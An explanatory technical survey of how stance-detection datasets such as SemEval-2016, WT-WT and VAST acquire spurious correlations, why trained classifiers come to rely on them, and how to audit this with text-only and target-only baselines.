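# Spurious correlations in stance-detection datasets and how classifiers exploit them

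## What stance detection asks and what counts as a shortcut

Stance detection is the task of working out from a piece of text whether its author is for or against a given target, such as a politician, a policy, a social movement, a rumour or a planned merger between two companies. Researchers use stance classifiers to gauge opinion on social media and build them into systems for checking facts and verifying rumours. AlDayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, attribute the field's rapid growth after 2016 to a competition that year at SemEval, a series of shared tasks in which many teams build systems for the same dataset.

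A stance classifier takes a text x and a target t and returns a label y, usually favour, against or none. The correct label depends on both inputs. In many datasets, though, the wording of x or the identity of t is enough to guess y, so a classifier trained on them can score well without relating the text to the target.

A tweet from a dataset about company mergers shows why a stance classifier needs both the text and the target. *Will-They-Won't-They* (WT–WT; Conforti, Berndt and colleagues, 2020) gives this example: "Merger hopes for Aetna-Humana remain, Anthem-Cigna not so much." The correct label is support if the target is the Aetna-Humana deal, and refute if it is Anthem-Cigna. A classifier that receives only the text must return the same label both times, so it gets at most one right. A classifier that receives only the target does no better in general, because it cannot distinguish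 this tweet from one announcing that the Aetna-Humana deal is dead.

Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021), in *tWT–WT*, counted the tweets that carry labels for different targets in several datasets and found only about 2% in WT–WT and none in the SemEval-2016 data. A rule that ignores the target can therefore fit the labels of nearly all the training examples.

### Stance, sentiment and argument

Stance is different from sentiment, the emotional tone of the language, though people often confuse them. Sentiment needs no target, so "I am happy" has a sentiment but no stance. The two can also be opposed, as in AlDayel and Magdy's example "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race", which is negative in sentiment but favourable to Hillary Clinton. Sometimes the opinion is about someone other than the target. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) pairs the target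 Donald Trump with the tweet "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup". The tweet praises Bush and never names Trump, but a reader can infer a stance against Trump.

The SemEval-2016 tweets have human labels for both stance and sentiment, so the overlap can be measured. AlDayel and Magdy found that only about 35% of the favour tweets were positive in sentiment. On atheism, 60% of the tweets were positive while 63% were against it. Across the whole dataset, the association between stance and sentiment was 0.12 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). That pooled figure probably understates the link, because if positive language tends to go with "against" on atheism and with "favour" elsewhere, the two patterns partly cancel.

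Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, ran a test that avoids this problem. They used human sentiment labels to predict stance and, for each target, treated positive sentiment as either favour or against, whichever scored better. This method favours sentiment about as much as possible. It scored 53.1 averaged over five targets, compared with 40.1 for always answering with the target's most common stance and 58.0 for a plain classifier built on word and character sequences. Sentiment therefore carries real information about stance in this data, which makes it a tempting substitute, but it still falls well short.

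Argument mining is the related task of finding sentences that give reasons for or against a topic. "School uniforms are awful" expresses a clear stance but is not an argument, because it gives no reason. The two fields share models and data, and researchers in both worry about shortcuts. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025), for instance, tests whether argument-mining models carry over from one benchmark to another or depend on signals specific to each benchmark's topics.

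### The datasets

Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from six datasets. Two are the SemEval-2016 and merger tweets. A third, RumourEval, has two editions and consists of posts in conversations about rumours. Li, Sosea and colleagues (2021), in *P-Stance*, collected tweets about three politicians during the 2020 US presidential election. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, built VAST (Varied Stance Topics) from comments on *New York Times* debates. Reuver, Verberne and colleagues (2021), in *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?*, used the UKP corpus, an argument-mining dataset, to re-run an earlier study.

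| Dataset | Size | Targets | Labels | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 Task 6 | 4,870 | Atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton, abortion; Donald Trump for testing only | favour, against, neither | Tweets |
| WT–WT | 51,284 | Five company mergers | support, refute, comment, unrelated | Tweets |
| RumourEval 2017 and 2019 | 5,568 and 8,574 | Rumours | support, deny, query, comment | Twitter threads; also Reddit in 2019 |
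| P-Stance | 21,574 | Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders | favour, against | Tweets |
| VAST | 23,525 annotated; 18,545 in the train/test split | 5,634 topics | pro, con, neutral | Comments on *New York Times* debates |
| UKP | 25,492 | Eight controversial topics | pro, con, no argument | Sentences from 400 web texts |

Reported dataset sizes vary from paper to paper. *Cross-Domain Label-Adaptive Stance Detection* (Hardalov, Arora and colleagues, 2021) lists only 11,139 sentences for the UKP corpus, which is exactly the number of pro and con sentences combined. Its version therefore leaves out the "no argument" class, more than half of the corpus, so scores on it are not comparable with scores on the full corpus.

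In WT–WT, "support" means that the tweet's author says the merger will happen, whether or not they welcome it. Conforti and colleagues give the example of a furious tweet predicting that cancer patients will suffer if CVS buys Aetna. Its label is "comment" because the author takes no position on whether the purchase will go through. Stance in this dataset is closer to a forecast than to an attitude, so moving a classifier from SemEval-2016 to WT–WT changes the task as well as the targets.

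"None" is the hardest label to define. The SemEval annotators could mark a tweet as neutral or as giving no clue about stance, but they chose neutral for fewer than 1% of tweets, and the organisers merged both options into "neither". For P-Stance, Li and colleagues dropped "none" because annotators had trouble agreeing on it. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.60 with the label and 0.81 without it. Dropping the label made the annotations more consistent, but it also means that a classifier trained on P-Stance is never trained to recognise tweets that take no position on the target.

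### Which targets the classifier has met

Results depend heavily on whether the test targets also occur in the training data. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (Jamadi Khiabani and Zubiaga, 2024) defines the in-target setting as one where training and testing use the same target. Most of the SemEval-2016 competition used this setting. For each of five targets, the earliest 70% of the tweets went into training and the latest 30% into testing.

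The cross-target setting holds one target out of training and uses it for testing. Conforti and colleagues trained on three healthcare mergers and tested on the fourth. On the UKP corpus, the usual procedure is to train on seven topics and test on the eighth, repeating until each topic has been held out once. A held-out target may still be very similar to the training targets. Healthcare mergers all go through regulators and courts, so much of the vocabulary that marks success or failure in three of them will also mark it in the fourth.

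Allaway and McKeown proposed zero-shot stance detection as a harder variant, with a large number of new topics at once and nobody choosing training topics for their relation to the new ones. The zero-shot part of their test set has 600 topics that never occur in training. They also checked for near-duplicates, such as "tax policy" beside "taxation policy", and found a close match in the training data for 16% of those topics. (With prompted language models, "zero-shot" usually means only that the prompt contains no worked examples. The model may have read a great deal about the target beforehand.)

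### Two scores

Both common scores are based on F1, which measures performance on one label at a time. Precision is the share of the classifier's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of texts with that label that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number of correct uses divided by the sum of the classifier's total uses of the label and the number of texts that have it.

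Take ten tweets, of which three are favour, five against and two none. Suppose a classifier gets two of the favour tweets right and calls the third against. It gets four of the against tweets right and calls the fifth favour. It calls both none tweets against. Then:

- favour: 2 correct, 3 uses, 3 true cases, so F1 = 4 / (3 + 3) = 0.67
- against: 4 correct, 7 uses, 5 true cases, so F1 = 8 / (7 + 5) = 0.67
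- none: 0 correct, so F1 = 0

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all three classes, which gives (0.67 + 0.67 + 0) / 3 = 0.44. The SemEval score averages only the favour and against classes, so the same ten predictions get (0.67 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.67.

The third class still has some effect on the SemEval score. If the classifier had labelled the two "none" tweets correctly, it would have predicted "against" five times instead of seven, which would have raised the F1 for "against" to 0.80 and the SemEval score to 0.73. Macro F1 would have risen much more, to 0.82. Mohammad and colleagues defended their choice by analogy with search engines. They argued that most tweets picked at random express nothing about a given target, so "neither" is background rather than what the user is looking for.

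Researchers can also either pool the tweets on all targets and compute the score once, or compute it for each target and average the results. The official SemEval ranking used the pooled score. The P-Stance paper reports "Fmacro", which is the favour-and-against score averaged over the three politicians, so it is not interchangeable with a macro F1 over pooled tweets.

### Spurious correlations and leakage

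A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a label and a feature that is not a reason for assigning it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a correlation. It works on the dataset but fails when the correlation changes, typically because the targets or the source of the texts have changed. Testing a classifier on texts from the same source cannot reveal a shortcut, because the test set contains the same correlation.

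Label leakage occurs when wording, sentiment or style is enough to predict the label without the target. Suppose a classifier trained on merger tweets has learned that "blocked" means refute. This rule works well when each tweet concerns a single deal, but it fails on a tweet reporting that a judge has blocked one merger and that another is going ahead. Kaushal and colleagues found that classifiers without access to the target performed almost as well as those with it on most of the Twitter datasets they tried, which suggests that these datasets contain a lot of label leakage.

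In target leakage, by contrast, the identity of the target predicts the label because the labels are unevenly spread over the targets. SemEval-2016 has a lot of it. In the test data, 73% of the climate-change tweets favour the proposition that climate change is a real concern, while on each of the other four targets between 58% and 73% are against. A rule that ignores the tweet and answers "favour" for climate change and "against" for everything else is right on 123 of the 169 climate tweets. There are about 304 favour tweets in all, so the rule's F1 for favour is 246 / (169 + 304) = 0.52. Its F1 for against is 0.78. Its pooled SemEval score is 65.2, compared with 67.8 for the best of the nineteen competing teams.

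The same rule scores 40.1 when averaged target by target. It gives only one answer within each target, so either favour or against scores zero and the average cannot exceed 50. Mohammad and colleagues report both the pooled and the per-target figures. Pooling inflates the score of any system that has learned which targets are unpopular, so a 65 on this benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing which average was used.

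A large language model can also be right for the wrong reason if its pretraining text included the test items, perhaps with their labels. This is not a correlation between a feature and a label, and the remedies for leakage do not address it. Even if every word and every target in a dataset were balanced, a model that had memorised the answers would still score well. The risk grows with a dataset's age, and old datasets are still in use. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) includes experiments on SemEval-2016 and WT–WT, which were ten and six years old by then.

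### Where the border is disputed

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on what counts as a reason for a label, and researchers do not fully agree about that. Reuver and colleagues discuss "pro-life" and "gun", two words that each belong to a single debate. "Pro-life" is useless in a dispute about nuclear energy, but a person who knows the abortion debate will rightly take it as a sign that the writer opposes abortion. Both sides of the gun debate use "gun", so if the word predicts a label, the most likely explanation is that the sampled sentences about guns happened to lean one way. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021), in *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, count words like "gun" as spurious features.

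Some dataset builders use a much broader definition of a shortcut. Li and colleagues stripped hashtags such as #NeverBernie from the ends of tweets because a model could read the stance directly from them. But #NeverBernie states a stance about as plainly as anyone could, so its link to the label is not an accident of sampling. Removing it makes the benchmark harder, which may be a good reason to do it, but it does not remove a spurious correlation.

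Part of the disagreement goes away if one judges the rule a classifier has learned and not the word it uses. Mohammad and colleagues cite a tweet that begins "The pregnant are more than walking incubators", labelled favour for the target "legalization of abortion". They point out that the same tweet would be labelled against if the target were "pro-life movement". The stance that the word "pro-life" suggests in a text also depends on the target. A classifier that connects the word to the target has good evidence, while one that has only learned to predict against whenever the word appears has a shortcut. The two can't be distinguished until the target is reworded.

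That leaves open how much topic knowledge a classifier should have. Reuver and colleagues think current models have too little, and suggest that future ones should represent facts such as the link between the Second Amendment and gun control. Their error analysis shows why cues that seem independent of topic are not necessarily safer. The argument that innocent people will die appears in several of the debates they studied, where it usually supports gun control but opposes abortion.

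## How datasets acquire shortcuts and why training favours them

A stance dataset can contain shortcuts even if every label is correct. Ten finance specialists labelled WT–WT, and when another expert relabelled 3,000 of its tweets, Cohen's kappa (scaled like Krippendorff's alpha) between the new labels and the official ones was 0.88. Yet WT–WT is one of the datasets on which a classifier that isn't given the target does almost as well as one that is. Most of the correlations enter when the builders choose which texts to collect and which targets to pair them with, rather than through careless annotation.

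### Searching by hashtag or keyword

Tweets about any one target are scarce in a random sample, so dataset builders search for them, and the search terms affect what the dataset contains. Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues describe their search for the SemEval-2016 data in *A Dataset for Detecting Stance in Tweets*. For each target, they listed hashtags they expected from supporters, such as #GOHILLARY, from opponents, such as #WhyIAmNotVotingForHillary, and from people on any side, such as #hillary2016. They fetched nearly two million tweets, dropped retweets and tweets with links, and kept those with the hashtag at the end, where they could usually delete it without spoiling the sentence. Annotators then labelled 1,000 tweets per target, drawn equally from the three hashtag groups where possible.

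Deleting the hashtag removes the most obvious cue, but people who use the same hashtag probably share other habits of wording. One of the paper's examples is "Benghazi questions need to be answered #Jeb2016 #HillNo". Without #HillNo, a reader who knows American politics can still infer opposition to Hillary Clinton from "Benghazi" and #Jeb2016. A classifier can make the same prediction without that knowledge if "Benghazi" goes with "against" in enough training tweets. Hashtags are only loosely linked to stance, since, as Mohammad and colleagues point out, a tweet with a supporter's hashtag may oppose the target.

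The organisers also found no hashtag that people mainly used to support the proposition that climate change is a real concern. Many of the favour tweets therefore came from searches for neutral hashtags such as #climatechange, while opponents had a hashtag of their own, #globalwarminghoax. The favour and against tweets on this target thus differ in how the search found them as well as in stance, and a classifier could learn either difference.

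A later filter may have made the cues even more obvious. Mohammad and colleagues kept only tweets on which at least 60% of the annotators chose the same label, which excluded about a quarter of the tweets. This made the labels more reliable, but it removed the tweets that people found hard to interpret, so the remaining tweets are probably worded more bluntly.

For WT–WT, Conforti and colleagues ran a keyword search for tweets that named both companies in a merger, or only one of them alongside a merger word such as "merge", "agreement" or "takeover". A tweet that names both Aetna and Humana is quite likely to be about their merger, but one with "Aetna" and "agreement" may be about anything. The annotation guidelines give "Aetna Announces Accountable Care Agreement with Weill Cornell Physicians" as an example of an "unrelated" tweet.

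Within the collected data, then, a merger word is a sign that the tweet may have matched the search through just one company name, which makes it more likely to be off the subject. The word counts fit this explanation. Kaushal and colleagues list "merge" and "agreement" among the five words most strongly associated with "unrelated", although "merge" would normally suggest that a tweet is about a merger. "Agreement" occurs in 16.7% of the tweets with that label. Neither paper tested this explanation, but if it is right, a different search query could weaken or reverse the correlation without any change in how people write.

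Surface wording is enough to identify many of the unrelated tweets. In Conforti and colleagues' experiments, a support vector machine working on short sequences of words and characters recognised 88.4% of them, compared with 84.0% for the human expert. Part of this difference probably comes from the classifier overusing the "unrelated" label, because it found only 41.2% of the "comment" tweets.

### One target per text

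When dataset builders collect texts by searching for a target, each text comes with a target already attached, and the builders rarely ask annotators about a second one. Among the six Twitter datasets that Kaushal and colleagues examined, WT–WT has the highest share of tweets labelled for more than one target, at 2%. The share is 0.9% in a dataset about pairs of politicians and zero in the other four, one of which, on the encryption debate, has only a single target. A tweet's labels may be the same for each target, so the share of tweets whose label changes with the target is at most 2% in any of these datasets.

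WT–WT has 51,284 labelled pairs but 50,210 different tweets, so at most 1,074 tweets (about 2%) can have a second target. The politicians dataset instead labels each tweet's stance towards both politicians in a pair. However, Kaushal and colleagues treated the pair as one target and trained separately for each politician, so their classifier never had to work out which politician the question was about.

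Pairing each text with one target also lets a text-only classifier exploit target-only cues. The classifier can often infer the target from the words in the text, then guess the most common stance for that target. For example, a SemEval tweet that mentions Benghazi almost certainly has Hillary Clinton as its target.

VAST is much better in this respect. Allaway and McKeown report a median of four topics per comment, and 952 of their 3,006 test examples involve a comment that is pro on one topic and con on another. These examples were harder for TGA Net, the classifier they designed for the dataset, which was right on 54.7% of them and 72.5% of the others.

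VAST's training data nevertheless rewards a classifier for treating stance as a property of the comment alone, because it repeats one label across several topics for the same comment. Crowd workers listed topics related to a comment, then gave a stance on a topic chosen by Allaway and McKeown, who copied that stance to the topics on the worker's list after finding that it usually applied there too. These copied labels make up 11,531 of the 23,525 examples. Allaway and McKeown kept them out of the test set because they are noisy, but left them in the training set.

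### Uneven opinion

People do not divide evenly over most targets, and WT–WT, like SemEval-2016, has lopsided label counts. In WT–WT, the balance of support and refute labels follows whether the merger went through. Conforti and colleagues collected tweets from a year before each proposed merger until six months after it took place, so their data include news of approvals and court rulings. CVS's purchase of Aetna went through, and its tweets have 2,469 support and 518 refute labels. The tweets about the merger of Anthem and Cigna, which the authorities blocked, have 970 support and 1,969 refute labels.

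These imbalances reflect real differences in opinion, not mistakes in the dataset. Evening them out would make the dataset a fairer test of whether a classifier can read a tweet's stance, but a worse estimate of what people thought. The imbalances become shortcuts when a classifier predicts stance from the merger's name instead of from what the tweet says about it.

Supporters and opponents of a target may also talk about different things. Annotators of the SemEval tweets recorded what each tweet expressed an opinion about. It was the target itself in 95% of favour tweets, but something else in 28% of against tweets. Given the label counts, about nine in ten of the tweets that express a stance through an opinion about something else are against the target. A classifier could learn that praise for another politician means opposition to the target. This rule works well enough for rival candidates,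 but it would fail if the target were a party and the tweet praised that party's candidate.

### Filling the neutral class

A stance-detection dataset needs neutral examples, which take no stance on their topic, but searching for opinionated text produces few of them. When Allaway and McKeown built VAST, annotation yielded only 350. They made the rest by taking existing comments and, with probability one half, pairing each with a random new topic that shared no words with the comment's own topics. This added 3,984, so more than nine in ten of VAST's neutral examples are mismatched pairs.

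A classifier can recognise such a pair by checking whether the comment and the topic are about the same subject. This check requires no understanding of stance, but it uses both inputs, so removing the text or the target will not reveal it as a shortcut. The published scores suggest that the check is easy. Allaway and McKeown report F1 for pro, for con and for the average of all three classes, so the neutral score can be calculated by subtraction. The three systems compared here are a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words occur in the comment and in the topic, and two classifiers that use BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. One BERT classifier processes the comment and topic separately, and the other processes them together.

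| System | Pro | Con | Neutral (derived) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.457 | 0.402 | 0.257 | 0.372 |
| BERT, separate | 0.473 | 0.522 | 0.509 | 0.501 |
| BERT, together | 0.545 | 0.591 | 0.823 | 0.653 |

Processing the two inputs together raises macro F1 by 0.15, but about 70% of that gain comes from the neutral class, and the pro and con scores rise by only 0.07 each. Most of the gain is in spotting random pairs of comments and topics, so the average can overstate how much better the joint model relates opinions to topics. Because real neutral comments are rare in VAST, the neutral F1 of 0.823 is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a comment that discusses the topic without taking a side.

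The SemEval organisers instead kept real tweets and discarded some of the surplus. Of their "neither" tweets, 81% express an opinion about something other than the target, which makes them a harder test than random pairings. Another 18% express no opinion about anything, and a classifier can recognise those without seeing the target. Kaushal and colleagues found that 91.4% of all opinionless tweets had the label "none". Using real tweets avoids mismatched pairs, but a classifier can still predict some labels from the text alone.

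### Claims written to order

In some datasets, annotators write the targets. For EZ-STANCE, a 2024 dataset of English tweets, annotators wrote three claims for each tweet, one that the tweet favours, one that it opposes and one towards which it is neutral. Because each tweet appears with all three labels, the tweet alone does not predict the label. The wording of the claim still might, since an annotator who needs a claim that the tweet opposes can restate the tweet's message and insert "not".

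The evidence that people do this comes mostly from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers there also write sentences to fit a prescribed label. *UNMASK* (2026) reviews this literature and lists negation and word overlap among the cues that models exploit. It also cites Gardner and colleagues (2021), who showed that systematic biases in annotation make spurious correlations more pronounced as a dataset grows. Adding examples tends to reduce chance imbalances, but not those caused by a habit the annotators share. If claims containing "not" are concentrated under "against", the dataset's builders therefore have to change the instructions or the sampling, because more data from the same procedure will have the same pattern. Claims in stance datasets are written through a very similar procedure, so it is reasonable to expect the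 same habits, though builders would have to check each dataset for them.

### What a sum of two scores cannot represent

Some classifiers have no way to express how a text and a target fit together. Take the merger tweet from WT–WT and an invented twin with the companies swapped:

| Text | Target: Aetna-Humana | Target: Anthem-Cigna |
|---|---|---|
| "Merger hopes for Aetna-Humana remain, Anthem-Cigna not so much" | support | refute |
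| "Merger hopes for Anthem-Cigna remain, Aetna-Humana not so much" | refute | support |

Suppose a classifier gives each text a score f and each target a score g, adds them, and answers "support" when the sum is positive and "refute" when it is negative. Write f₁ and f₂ for the two texts, g₁ for Aetna-Humana and g₂ for Anthem-Cigna. To get the table right it needs

- f₁ + g₁ > 0 and f₂ + g₂ > 0 for the two support cells
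- f₁ + g₂ < 0 and f₂ + g₁ < 0 for the two refute cells

Adding the support conditions gives f₁ + f₂ + g₁ + g₂ > 0, while adding the refute conditions gives f₁ + f₂ + g₁ + g₂ < 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so a classifier that only adds a text score and a target score can get at most three of the four cells right. It needs a term that depends on the text and the target jointly. If the two texts are coded +1 and −1, and the two targets are coded the same way, the product of the codes gives the right answer in every cell. This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR).

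The bag-of-words system in VAST is an additive classifier. It gives a weight to each word in the comment and each word in the topic, so its score is the sum of a comment part and a topic part. Its neutral F1 of 0.257 is what one would expect, because a sum of separate scores can't capture a mismatch between comment and topic. Some of BERT's lead over this system comes from encoding far more about word meanings. Comparing the two BERT systems better isolates the effect of processing comment and topic together, although the one that processes them separately still has a small network on top that can combine them to some extent.

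A classifier that can represent the relation will not necessarily learn it. If each text in the table had come with only one target, one of the two cells in each row would be missing, and a text score alone could fit the remaining cells. WT–WT is roughly like this. It has about 50,000 tweets and five mergers, so about 250,000 cells are possible, but annotators filled only about a fifth of them, nearly always one per row. A model such as BERT can use the target, but training on this data does little to make it do so.

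### How a cue uses up the training signal

An invented dataset illustrates what happens when a cue and the true relation are both available. It has 100 examples labelled favour or against, and the cue agrees with the label in 90 of them. The cue equals +1 when it points to favour and −1 when it points to against. A logistic classifier multiplies this value by a weight w and converts the result into a probability of favour, 1 / (1 + e^(−w × cue)). The residual error on an example is 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to the correct label.

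Before training w is 0, every probability is 0.5, and the residual errors add up to 50. Raising w reduces the error on 90 examples and increases it on 10. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a weight in proportion to the sum of these errors, with a plus sign where the feature agrees with the label and a minus sign where it disagrees. The cue's weight therefore stops moving when the two groups cancel, which happens when the classifier gives the label suggested by the cue a probability of 0.9. At that point w = ln 9, or about 2.2. The 90 ordinary examples now have an error of 0.1 each and the 10 counterexamples 0.9 each:

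90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9 = 18

Now give the classifier a second feature that encodes the true text-target relation and agrees with the label every time. The push on its weight equals the total residual error. It would have been 50 at the start, and it is 18 once the classifier has learned the cue. The loss is more drastic for more reliable cues:

| Examples in which the cue agrees | Weight of the cue | Error left | Error per counterexample |
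|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 42 | 0.70 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| 98 of 100 | 3.89 | 3.9 | 0.98 |

A smaller push slows learning but doesn't necessarily prevent it. In this model, the weight on the perfect feature would keep growing and, with unlimited training, would come to dominate the cue. But real training runs are short. Allaway and McKeown trained their BERT classifiers for up to 20 passes through the data, stopping sooner if the scores levelled off. A network also has to construct a feature for the relation from the text and the target, while a cue word is already in the input.

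### Why simple features come first

Research on why training favours shortcuts has mostly used images, number puzzles or equations. On stance data, researchers have measured the outcome of training, for instance by removing the target and finding that the classifier's score hardly drops. None of the studies below followed a stance classifier through training to see whether it learned cue words before it learned to use the target, so applying their findings to stance detection is an inference.

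Geirhos and colleagues named shortcut learning in a 2020 paper. Shah and colleagues, the same year, traced it to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) summarises their finding by saying that networks converge to the simplest function consistent with the training data. That alone would not explain why a network relies on a cue that is right 90% of the time, because such a cue is not fully consistent with the data. But the preference for simple rules seems to hold even when they fit the data less well. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which networks relied on easy linear features over harder nonlinear ones that predicted the label better.

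Researchers still dispute why networks have this preference. Wormhole Dynamics reports two views. According to one, rules with a short description occupy most of the space of possible weights. According to the other, the bias already exists in untrained networks with random weights and comes from common activation functions such as ReLU. If the bias is part of a network's design, changing the training algorithm will do little to reduce it, and someone building a stance classifier would do better to change the data.

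Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compressing the labels into as few bits as possible, counting both the rule and the corrections for its errors. A cue that is right 90% of the time needs about 0.47 bits of corrections per example. If the true relation makes no errors but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the cue, it gives the shorter total after about 2,100 examples. If the cue is right 98% of the time, this takes about 7,100 examples. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many bits the stance relation takes. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order this account predicts. They also identify cases in which more data does harm, because it makes complicated but unreliable cues worth learning.

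Whether a network relies on a feature depends on how easily it can extract that feature, as well as how often the feature agrees with the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that the spurious feature dominates in a linear model when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and true features in the input and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At 90% agreement, the spurious feature must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the true one, but at 98% it needs to be only about 1.04 times as strong. A word like "blocked" probably meets this condition easily when the true feature is a relation that the network must first assemble. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) likewise found in image experiments that networks learned a shortcut more easily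 the more strongly it correlated with the label.

The loss of training signal in the 100-example calculation is called gradient starvation, a term *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined for cases in which frequent features leave too little gradient for rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a small network had to separate two classes of points in a plane. With one arrangement of the points, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift made a straight boundary sufficient, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary. The horizontal coordinate is like a cue in the earlier table that agrees with the label 100 times out of 100, leaving almost no error to drive the learning of anything else.

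*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) provides the theory closest to stance detection. The inputs are strings of +1 and −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, the third entry is a cue that usually matches the label, and the rest are noise. If the first entry stands for the text and the second for the target, this is the pattern of the merger table with a cue word added. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network learns the cue first and exponentially fast. The resulting large margins on examples where the cue matches the label then slow all further learning. When counterexamples are rare enough, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples that match the cue and to zero on the counterexamples, even with about as many training examples as would be enough to learn the relation between the first two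 entries if there were no cue.

That last result covers only the case where the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the relation too, in a separate group of neurons, while keeping the cue. A stance classifier that learned both could do well on ordinary examples and many counterexamples and still partly rely on cue words.

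In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) conclude that computing each update from the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while computing it from small random batches favours the true feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar also used random batches, but found that training favoured the shortcut. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, since LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires very large batches, which behave much like the whole dataset. Li, Gai and Zhang also assume that the network already contains separate parts for the shortcut and the true feature. That is a strong assumption for stance detection, where the difficulty is building the part for the true feature. Smaller batches are easy to try, but this theory is not a strong reason to expect much from them.

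### What rare counterexamples can do

Once a classifier has learned the cue in the 100-example set, each of the 10 counterexamples has nine times the error of an ordinary example. Together they now account for half of the total error, up from a tenth at the start. A few examples that contradict the cue could therefore have a large influence late in training. Tu and colleagues reported in 2020 that much of the robustness of pretrained language models on inference and paraphrase tasks comes from a similar minority of counterexamples in the training data.

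Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found an extreme version of this effect. They trained small transformers, the same type of network as BERT, to say whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was the parity of the largest number, which matched the answer in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training examples. They counted a run as successful if the network at some point correctly answered all 2,048 test examples, which were chosen so that the shortcut failed. With two layers and two attention heads, 0 of 30 runs succeeded at 50% agreement, 13 at 70% and 23 at 90%. With one layer and one head, the trend was the opposite, with 10, 2 and 0 successes.

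Chou and Hoang argue that ordinary examples stop contributing to training once the shortcut handles them, which leaves the counterexamples to drive the rest. They describe their evidence as correlational, and this cannot fully explain the successes. In the one-layer networks at 90% agreement, the counterexamples also ended up with about nine times the gradient of the ordinary examples, yet no run succeeded. The network must also be capable of learning the better rule. The successes were fragile too. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs reached a perfect score at some point, but 15 of those later lost it.

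Chou and Hoang's result is not enough reason to leave a stance dataset unbalanced. They trained for 15,000 passes through the data, hundreds of times more than Allaway and McKeown, and at 90% agreement their training set still contained about 1,600 counterexamples. Stance datasets also differ in how a counterexample affects training. Suppose a classifier associates "blocked" with refute and is then trained on a tweet that contains the word but is labelled "support". If every tweet has one target, the classifier can fit the exception by using another word in the tweet. Its rule improves but still depends only on the text. Every text-only rule fails only when the same tweet occurs with two targets and a different label for each. Such tweets are rare in WT–WT and absent from SemEval-2016.

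## Testing a classifier with the target or the text removed

The most direct check for leakage is to remove either the target or the text and retrain the classifier. A high score without the target suggests label leakage, and a high score without the text suggests target leakage.

### The procedure

An audit needs four scores on the same test set:

1. the full classifier, trained and tested on text and target together
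2. the text-only classifier, which is the same model trained and tested with the target deleted
3. the target-only classifier, which is the same model trained and tested with the text deleted
4. the majority-class guess, which gives every test item the most common label in the training data

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, list retraining as a separate step. The text-only classifier is a new model trained on examples with the target removed. With BERT, this means starting again from the pretrained weights. Retraining measures how well a model can predict the dataset's labels from the text alone, whereas blanking out the target at test time measures how much a classifier trained on both relies on the target.

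If a dataset has only a few targets, the target-only classifier doesn't need a neural network. It can predict the most common training label for each target. If annotators wrote a new claim as the target for every text, almost no target repeats, so a network is needed to detect cues in the claims, such as "not".

Each classifier also needs its own search for good training settings. Settings that suit the full classifier may handicap the text-only one, which would make the target look more useful than it is. Vamvas and Sennrich (2020) repeated the search for every variant they tested on *X-Stance*, a dataset of comments by Swiss election candidates. Each classifier also needs several runs with different random seeds, because the gaps between classifiers are often only one to three points.

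A classifier with no target input can still get information about the target from its training data. Mohammad and colleagues trained a separate support vector machine for each of the five SemEval-2016 targets. Using only word and character sequences, the classifiers scored 69.0, and adding a feature for whether the tweet names the target raised this only to 69.1. Because each classifier trained on tweets about a single target, these scores do not show how well a classifier does without knowing the target. Testing that requires training a classifier on the tweets for all targets mixed together.

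### Where the test comes from

The test became well known through natural language inference, where each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it. The question makes no sense without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67.0% of the test items in SNLI, a large inference dataset, where always guessing the most common class gets 34.3%. On the two test sets of a second dataset, MultiNLI, the classifier got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for guessing the most common class.

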